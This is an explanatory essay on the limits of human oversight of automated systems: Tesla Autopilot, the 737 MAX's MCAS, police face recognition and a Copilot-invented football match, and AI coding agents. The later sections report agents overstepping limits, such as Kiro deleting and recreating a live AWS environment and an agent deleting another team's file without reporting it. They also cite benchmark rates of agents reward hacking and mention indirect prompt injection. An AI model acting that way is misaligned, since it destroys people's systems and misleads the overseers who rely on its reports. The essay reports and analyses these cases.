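In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and it later counted 20 crashes in updated cars. We can't tell from that count whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how far those cars had driven. But a safeguard that inattentive drivers can switch off has the same weakness as a warning, because it still depends on them.

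In May 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraud claim against Tesla proceed over a 2023 crash that killed the driver of a Model S when the car, on Autopilot, hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. Tesla settled the case in September 2026, before a jury could hear it (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name broke the state's advertising rules, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and the department dropped the threat in February 2026.

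A more modest name costs little and corrects a false belief before the driver gets in, but it probably solves only part of the problem. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. A new name would not prevent the other 93% from becoming inattentive after a few months in which the car steered well.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

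Unlike McGee, airline pilots train for years, practise emergencies in simulators, work in pairs and follow written checklists. If training could make people reliable at correcting a machine's failures, it should have done so for 737 pilots.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which can make the nose rise too readily when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a sensor on the side of the nose showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

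The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed and showed a steep angle in normal flight, the software would push the nose down. An early version of MCAS also required a second kind of measurement before it acted, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. According to the 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, Boeing later extended the system to lower speeds, dropped the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot used the switches on the control column to bring the nose back up.

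On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

### Four seconds

Boeing justified a cheaper design with a single sensor partly by relying on the skill it expected of pilots. American rules do not allow one failure to cause a catastrophe. In line with federal guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it within about four seconds. It therefore did not classify the failure as catastrophic, so the rules allowed it to use one sensor.

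The House report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. He called the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would face a shift of about 1.1 degrees. After ten seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees.

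The crews that crashed also had much more to deal with than the test pilots. In its safety recommendations of September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause the movement. In a real flight, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air pilots therefore faced several apparent emergencies at once.

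The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to have Boeing reassess its assumptions, taking all those alerts into account. It wanted Boeing to improve the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not respond as assumed. The board also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions in any new aircraft, and standards for cockpit systems that help crews see which problem to deal with first. Meeting those standards would be the designer's job, since training can't make six alarms easier to tell apart.

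### The training Boeing tried to avoid

In the hospital and the law firm, a provider can use training to avoid changing its product, whereas Boeing had an incentive to avoid training. Airlines already had thousands of pilots qualified on the older 737, so a MAX that needed no simulator training would be cheaper to introduce. According to the House report, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

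This affected what Boeing disclosed. In 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In 2016, the chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots moving from the older model took a short computer course that did not mention it. Internal messages that Boeing later gave to Congress show that its staff talked Lion Air out of simulator training in 2017.

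In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the part of the FAA that decides how much training pilots need. (A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud the following year.)

A simulator session might not have saved either flight, because instructors who did not know about MCAS would have had crews practise something else. But a session that reproduced the failed sensor with all its alarms would have tested dozens of ordinary crews in a way Boeing never did, and some of them would presumably have taken longer than four seconds. A training duty can therefore put useful pressure on a provider, as long as the people who design the course know how the product fails. If buyers dislike paying for courses, the duty also gives the provider a reason to hide the failure.

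### Boeing's reply

Boeing maintained that crews did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for its failure. Every 737 pilot learns this "runaway stabiliser" procedure, whose last steps include flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. In April 2019 Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures.

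A flight the day before the Lion Air crash is some evidence for this. Another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the switches after several unwanted stabiliser movements, and landed safely. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit as a passenger. He had no controls to handle, so he may have found it easier to notice what the stabiliser was doing.

The two pilots flying the next day had no such help, and the fault looked different from the one in their checklist, which described a stabiliser that moved continuously. MCAS stopped whenever they used the switches on the control column, and started again five seconds after they let go. On older 737s, pulling back on the column also halts a runaway stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled that feature on the MAX whenever MCAS was active. The captain knew how to counter each movement and did so more than 20 times, but nobody had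 told him what was causing them. He then handed over to the first officer, who countered them less effectively, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and pointed to the cut-out switches, and the Ethiopian crew had been told about it. The pilots used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance and flying very fast, and they could not turn the heavy hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the stabiliser's power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

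The pilots also left the engines at take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. The NTSB, commenting on the Ethiopian investigation, agreed that MCAS had caused the unwanted movements but maintained that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. That may well be true, but a professional crew, four months after a specific warning, used the right switches and still lost the aircraft because it missed another step.

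In December 2018, FAA staff roughly estimated that even with such a warning, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told a hearing a year later that the calculation assumed 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. Even at that success rate, the expected result was a fatal crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

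### What had to change before the aircraft flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 but required changes to the software and, for the first time, simulator training for every MAX pilot.

| Condition | Risk it deals with |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | One failed sensor pushes the nose down |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep | The software wears the pilots out by starting again |
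| Pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the column | The crew runs out of strength or control |
| A working alert shows that the sensors disagree | Pilots cannot tell why they are getting other alarms |
| Boeing separates certain wires to the stabiliser | A short circuit moves the stabiliser |
| Revised checklists and simulator training | Pilots mishandle false alarms, or a runaway stabiliser from another cause |

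The alert in the fourth row existed in 2018 but did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had discovered this in 2017 and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update.

This division of work follows the order that safety engineers recommend, with design changes first and training for the hazards that remain. The software now prevents the failure that killed 346 people, whoever is flying. If the FAA had required only training, it would have relied on every crew doing within a few seconds what took the Ethiopian pilots 35. Crews still need training because a broken sensor can set off the stick shaker and false speed warnings on a MAX, and the stabilizer trim motor can run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS. They therefore have to practise flying through false warnings and turning the trim wheel by hand. European regulators also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit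 breaker, which removes a distraction that they could otherwise only be trained to tolerate.

### How quickly a person can take over

To take over, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and then act. Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond, and Tesla tells drivers to be ready "at any time". Both companies treat these steps as a single act, but training affects each step differently.

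McGee failed at the first. Once he looked up, he knew what to do, and he told the police that he hit the brakes the minute he saw the truck. This seems to be the usual pattern for drivers. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it identified 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. In most of the crashes it analysed, drivers braked or steered too late or not at all. They had enough time to react but were not watching the road. Teaching them how to brake would not have helped, and any training in paying attention has to counteract months of driving in which nothing went wrong.

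The pilots were attentive from the moment the stick shaker activated. They had trouble diagnosing the fault because the alarms indicated several different problems and the manual left out the cause. Training can help a great deal with diagnosis, but only if it covers the actual fault, and Boeing's did not. Blaming either crew for being slow would make its members what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

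Even when drivers get a clear request to take over, their response times vary widely. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a driving simulator at motorway speed, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 62 mph, the slowest would have travelled almost half a mile in that time. The average response time is of little use to a provider planning for such drivers, because the crashes will come from the slowest ones.

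A provider that relies on a person to step in can adapt the test with planted errors by adding the real alarms and a long uneventful period beforehand. It can then compare the time nearly all users need to respond with the time available. Boeing had one such result in 2012, when a test pilot took more than twice as long as the safety case assumed, even though he knew he was being tested. Tesla had better data because its cars sent back records of owners driving on real roads, including one who had failed the attention check 23 times in three months.

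## Police use of face matching and chatbots

A detective usually has days to check a possible face match, far longer than a driver or pilot has to correct a machine. Police forces rely heavily on that check. They tell officers that a match is only a lead and train them to look for other evidence. Detectives have still arrested innocent people because of a match. British police also kept using an algorithm they knew was biased while officials assured the public that trained reviewers would catch its errors.

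### How a face search works

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software scores every photo in a database by how similar its face is to the one in the picture, then returns a candidate list of the best matches. Police can also set a threshold, the minimum score a photo needs to get onto the list. A human reviewer then decides whether any of the candidates could be the person in the picture.

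The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the results of a search depend on the threshold. The laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use on their national database. It ran about 3,500 searches for people whose photo was in a test database and 3,900 for people whose photo was not. The table applies the error rates from this test to 1,000 searches, 500 of each kind.

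| Threshold | Right person found (500 searches for people in the database) | Wrong person returned (500 searches for people not in it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 460 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 487 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 495 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 498 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 499 | 163 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 35 more of the right people and adds 14 false matches. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only four more and adds about 150 false matches. With no threshold, nearly every search returns somebody, even if the suspect has never been in the database.

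Real searches are harder than these laboratory tests. The laboratory used sharp photos of volunteers, whereas a camera still may be dark or blurred, which can lower the score of a true match and tempt police to lower the threshold. The national database holds about 19 million images, compared with about 180,000 in the test database, so it contains many more people who happen to look like the suspect. The reviewer sees only the most similar of them, and lookalikes are much harder to tell apart than random people.

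### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The state police, who ran the search, marked the result as a lead only. A detective then put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home.

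Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that helped to represent him, he alleged that the detective had misled the judge who issued the warrant by leaving out important facts. He also alleged that the city had neither a policy on face recognition nor training on its dangers. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without admitting liability.

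The lineup added very little to the software's match, though it looked like corroboration. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then picked him for the same reason. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that a lineup of this kind led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved face matching.

Warnings have not prevented wrongful arrests based on face matches. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that in most known American cases, officers arrested an innocent person after being warned that the match was only a lead. Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, reports that Detroit police wrongly arrested residents under an earlier rule that a match was only a tip.

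The settlement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), required Detroit to train every current detective and supervisor in the precinct units that use face recognition within a year. The course covers how a search works, how poor images reduce accuracy, and studies showing that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin. New detectives learn this in detective school, and all sworn officers study the rules every year. Detectives must confirm that they have taken the course before they can request a search.

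Most of the settlement's other rules limit what officers can do, however well they remember the course:

- Police may search only when investigating certain violent crimes or a serious home break-in. A shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows from it.
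- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view the lineup.
- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records.

The examiner must also report anything that makes the picture less reliable, how many other photos of the same person are in the database, and when each was taken. If the software matched one old photo of a man but not three recent ones, the detective has a reason to doubt the match.

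These rules would probably have stopped the case against Williams at several points, even if the detective had learned nothing from the training. The settlement introduced the rules and the training together, so a fall in wrongful arrests would not show how much the training had contributed.

Officers who break the rules commit major misconduct, for which the stated remedy is dismissal. The settlement places no duties on DataWorks Plus, the software's supplier, which is named only beside a tick box on a form. Williams had not sued the company. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, but only against the police and the city.

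### How well people compare faces

People who review face matches make many mistakes, and experience with the software does not necessarily help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors more than half the time on lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, scored 20 percentage points higher.

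Short courses do not seem to turn ordinary officers into specialists. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Alice Towler and colleagues tested trainees before and after professional courses. Courses of an hour or half a day had no effect on accuracy, although more than 90% of trainees believed they had improved. Three-day training brought modest gains. Specialists may owe their advantage to years of practice with feedback, or to natural ability that led employers to select them, neither of which a short course can provide.

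Detroit's course has a more realistic aim. It teaches detectives why they need evidence that has nothing to do with the face, rather than trying to make them good at comparing faces. A detective needs no special talent to apply this lesson, because a phone record can show where a suspect was even when the two faces look identical.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Suppose 100 innocent people appear on candidate lists and each reviewer wrongly accepts one in ten. If their errors were unrelated, two reviewers would together accept only one innocent person. But both look at the same blurred picture beside the same lookalike, so the second will often make the same mistake as the first, particularly if he knows what the first decided. (The EU AI Act has a two-person rule for some face identification systems, with an exception for police.)

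### The bias in Britain's national database

The National Physical Laboratory also compared the algorithm's errors across groups. These are its false match rates in searches for people who were not in the database.

| People in the picture | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% |

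The figure for white people is very imprecise because they had so few false matches, but the gap between them and the other two groups at the 0.80 threshold is far too large to be chance. At 0.85 the differences were no longer statistically significant, and at 0.90 there were no false matches. However, at 0.90 the algorithm found people who were in the database at unequal rates: 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

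Reviewers can reduce the number of false matches and still leave one racial group with far more of them than another. If police run 25,000 searches for white people and 25,000 for Asian people, none of whom are in the database, about 10 searches in the first group and 1,000 in the second return a false match at the error rates for the 0.80 threshold. Reviewers who wrongly accept one in ten false matches from each group would pass on one from the first and 100 from the second. To remove the difference, training would have to make reviewers accept false matches of Asian faces a hundred times less often than those of white faces. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have removed it in this test.

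Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. At the usual 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

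The complaint is worth considering because some of the missing leads would have pointed to real burglars and rapists, but the fall in leads does not show how many. If most of the lost leads were wrong, the higher threshold mainly saved detectives' time. Police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads and counted how many were right. That count would have been a better basis for the decision than the total number of leads.

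The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's setting the algorithm finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's tests, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below found that many, so the police's threshold may be in that range. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such software, cites official figures showing that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match.

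### The reliance on trained reviewers

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it said that a trained user and an investigating officer had always been required to check every possible match by eye. The police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of this, and the Home Office reported that the police were confident the existing safeguards protected the public from the bias. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November of that year.

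The laboratory's tests covered only the algorithm and expressly excluded any correction by reviewers, so they were not the source of that confidence. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces were less confident, and Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* quotes their view that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

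A better version of the software may have been available for some time. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, but this is the seller's own claim, and the laboratory did not test the newer version. If the claim is true, the provider had already improved the design, and the deployer relied on training instead of installing the upgrade.

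The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm with one from another company, Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that police can set the new algorithm to search accurately with no significant difference between groups. The department planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. Until the replacement was ready, police had the old algorithm and the reissued training.

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles from where he had been, after a false match from the national facial recognition system. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force later wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the images themselves before arresting him.

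This reply treats the officers' check as if it removed the bias. The officers may well have been impartial, but they only compared Choudhury's photo with the burglar's because the algorithm had selected it. The studies of face matching also suggest that the officers' agreement was weak evidence. Choudhury has instructed lawyers to seek damages from the force on grounds including false imprisonment and discrimination, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

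In November 2026 the police inspectorate published its review of these searches, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR) because they search stored images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not look for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several people. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

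Eleven months after the police reissued their guidance, some investigators still had not absorbed its most basic point. Local Government Lawyer reported that the data protection regulator had also called, in its audits, for better training of staff who use the technology. More training would help an investigator who thinks a match is evidence, but it would do much less for a careful one who faces two very similar photos.

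### A football match that never took place

Chatbots can also put false information into police work, but an officer can check much of it more easily than a face match. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised Aston Villa not to give visiting fans any tickets for its match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider. The report said that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

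The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and members of Parliament that the force had not used AI. Another member of the force told the inspectors that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Guildford had blamed a Google search, but on 14 January he apologised and admitted that the source was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

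The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. Most of the others exaggerated the disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and he did not attribute any of them to AI. For example, the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, while Dutch police described one Maccabi fan who ended up in a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's assessment. The invented match was not in the briefings that led to the original advice, though Cooke thought the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind.

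Cooke's letter does not mention training in AI. It criticises the force for bypassing its own procedures, since some of the material had not passed through its intelligence unit and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in the report. Anyone can look up a football result in a minute, so it is fair to expect the police to have caught the error. In this respect, the case is more like the lawyers' invented citations than a face match. But the software could also run such a check itself, as it could with citations.

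The force and the fans bore the consequences. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). Under an acting chief, the force suspended its use of Copilot and referred itself to the police complaints body (Particle.news, *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*). In his letter, Cooke names Microsoft's product only as the source of the error and asks nothing of the company.

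### People who received no warning

Neither Williams nor Choudhury chose the software or was warned about it, and neither could have avoided the error by being careful. The police had Williams's photo because he held a driving licence, and Choudhury's because of an earlier mistaken arrest in 2021, as Eastern Eye reports. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects someone in the database, who may not know that a search has taken place, and does not directly affect the unknown person in the picture.

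The argument for warning a doctor instead of the patient does not apply to a detective, because a detective does not act for the suspect. He is trying to solve a case, and a match helps him do that. A warning to him therefore protects the suspect much less than a warning to a doctor protects a patient, even if both professionals understand it equally well.

Deleting photos protects people without relying on the detective, because a search cannot return someone who is not in the database. The inspectorate found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and deleting those images would have protected the people in them more than any training course.

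People also need to know about a match before they can challenge it. Detroit police must now give prosecutors the full search report when they used face matching in a case with charges. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch said after the inspectorate's review that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without finding out why. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before that review, promised new legislation and an independent watchdog. One useful power for the watchdog would be to make police publish the threshold they use and the number of false matches their reviewers accept.

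## Coding agents and the claim of user error

Unlike a face match, which does harm only when an officer acts on it, a coding agent can do damage directly. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. A programmer might ask one to fix a slow web page, and it would read the code, edit files, run tests and, if it had access, change the live system that customers use. Amazon blamed user error for a service outage in December 2025, which reportedly happened after its engineers let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system.

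### What the user can still check

The user of an ordinary chatbot reads an answer and decides what to do with it. An engineer did the same in one of Amazon's later incidents, in March 2026. Amazon said the engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have checked the advice first, much as a lawyer can look up a citation.

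The user has to control an agent in other ways. Before it starts, she can set permissions for what it can read, change or delete. While it works, she can approve or refuse individual actions. Afterwards she can review what it did, which is soon enough to fix a bad edit that has not gone live but too late to recover a deleted database that had no backup.

Requiring approval for every action demands the most attention, though it sounds safest. Suppose an engineer's coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request a month is dangerous. Over 20 working days she sees 4,000 requests. At ten seconds each, she spends about 11 hours reading them to stop one. Long before then she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, or turn the requests off. If the agent asked only before deleting something or changing the live system, perhaps twice a day, she would see 40 requests a month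 and be much more likely to notice the dangerous one. The provider largely decides which design she gets.

### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, allowed the AI coding tool Kiro to make certain changes. Its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption to a customer-facing system lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and given them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee described this outage and another, involving the tool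 Amazon Q Developer, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The company said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

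Both accounts describe an interruption in December, the involvement of an AI tool (a coincidence, according to Amazon) and access that was too broad. They differ on how serious the interruption was, whether a second incident affected AWS, and whether to call the cause AI or user error. Amazon's published reply does not mention the deletion.

Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made this one. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle that, it would have to publish the number of incidents per thousand changes, for agents and for people. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of an internal document from March 2026 named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents on the retail website, but somebody deleted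 the phrase before the meeting that was to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

Users of other agents have complained of similar behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 622 of them about destructive actions. The reports are unverified and don't show how many tasks went well.

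After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. The Decoder also lists staff training among the new safeguards, but Amazon's published reply does not. If the software enforces peer review, an engineer in a hurry cannot skip it, though the review still depends on a colleague reading the change properly.

### A default that would have stopped the deletion

Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, but this did not prevent the outage. It is unclear whether the engineer had turned the requests off or had approved the deletion. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that the requests were off.

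Narrower permissions probably would have prevented the deletion. AWS could have given the agent its own role, a set of permissions that let it edit code and rebuild test environments but not delete anything in production. The deletion would have failed whatever the engineer had clicked. Amazon's own explanation supports this as much as the newspaper's does, because if excessive access was the cause, less access would have prevented the deletion. AWS could also have locked live environments so that nobody could delete one until a second person removed the lock. The lock would protect against human mistakes too, so Amazon's point about "any developer tool" supports using one.

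Strict defaults can block necessary work. An agent that cannot touch production cannot repair an urgent fault there. Engineers delete and rebuild test environments all the time, so if the agent refused to delete anything, they would soon find a way around the rule. The provider also cannot know which of a customer's systems are live unless the customer labels them. But it can start every agent with a limited role and make the customer widen it deliberately. If an engineer then widened the role carelessly, "user error" would be a fair description, as it would be for the supermarket that took the guard off its meat grinder. The permissions at AWS were "broader than expected", which suggests that nobody there had widened them on purpose.

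### Why the label mattered

Amazon was both the provider of Kiro and the deployer whose engineers used it, so it could not pass the losses to anyone else. It still had commercial reasons to care whether the outage was labelled user error. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon sells Kiro by subscription. A flaw in Kiro would worry every subscriber, whereas a badly configured access role at AWS is a problem only for AWS.

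Subscribers can expect the same explanation from Amazon if an agent deletes one of their own databases. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, an AWS spokesperson said, "Users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". A European firm that lost a database this way would have to rely on its contract, like the company that closed a branch over an invented sales figure. Article 4 of the AI Act would not require Amazon to change Kiro's defaults.

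Inside Amazon, calling a failure user error can affect both the remedy and the blame. If the user was at fault, training and review seem sufficient and Kiro can stay as it is. The engineers also had less freedom than "user" implies, and they may not have set the permissions themselves. Engadget reports that Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its staff, and Gizmodo reports that it steered them towards Kiro and away from rival tools.

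"User error" could mean a mistake by the engineer who ran Kiro, the person who configured the role, or the managers who let agents inherit their operators' permissions. An AI literacy course would normally be aimed at the engineer. Amazon was more precise after the March outages, when it said that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", acknowledging both a person's mistake and a missing safeguard.

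The March remedies are also disputed. Roytburg reports that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site and admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules and, according to Fortune (2026), said that junior engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon did say that it had updated its internal guidance. New guidance may correct the outdated advice, but limiting how far one mistake can spread would also reduce the damage from future bad advice, whatever its source.

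### How much agents differ before anyone trains the user

An employer's choice of model also affects how much risk it takes on. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures reward hacking, among other things. An agent reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished but defeats the task's purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example that resembles the Kiro deletion. An agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

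Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

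At these rates, the best model would cheat in 8 of 1,000 similar runs and the worst in 628. Staff using the worst model would have to catch almost 99% of cases to do as well as staff who used the best one and checked nothing, and no training course is likely to achieve that.

Cheating rates differ widely between two of Google's models, and Anthropic's rate fell by 10 points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so providers can evidently reduce cheating. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. The Decoder quotes AISI's finding that cheating is "substantially shaped by" training techniques, not just by a model's capability.

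The exact ranking is less certain. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain the differences among the best models, but not the gap between top and bottom. Rates in everyday work may also differ from those in 25 chosen scenarios. A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

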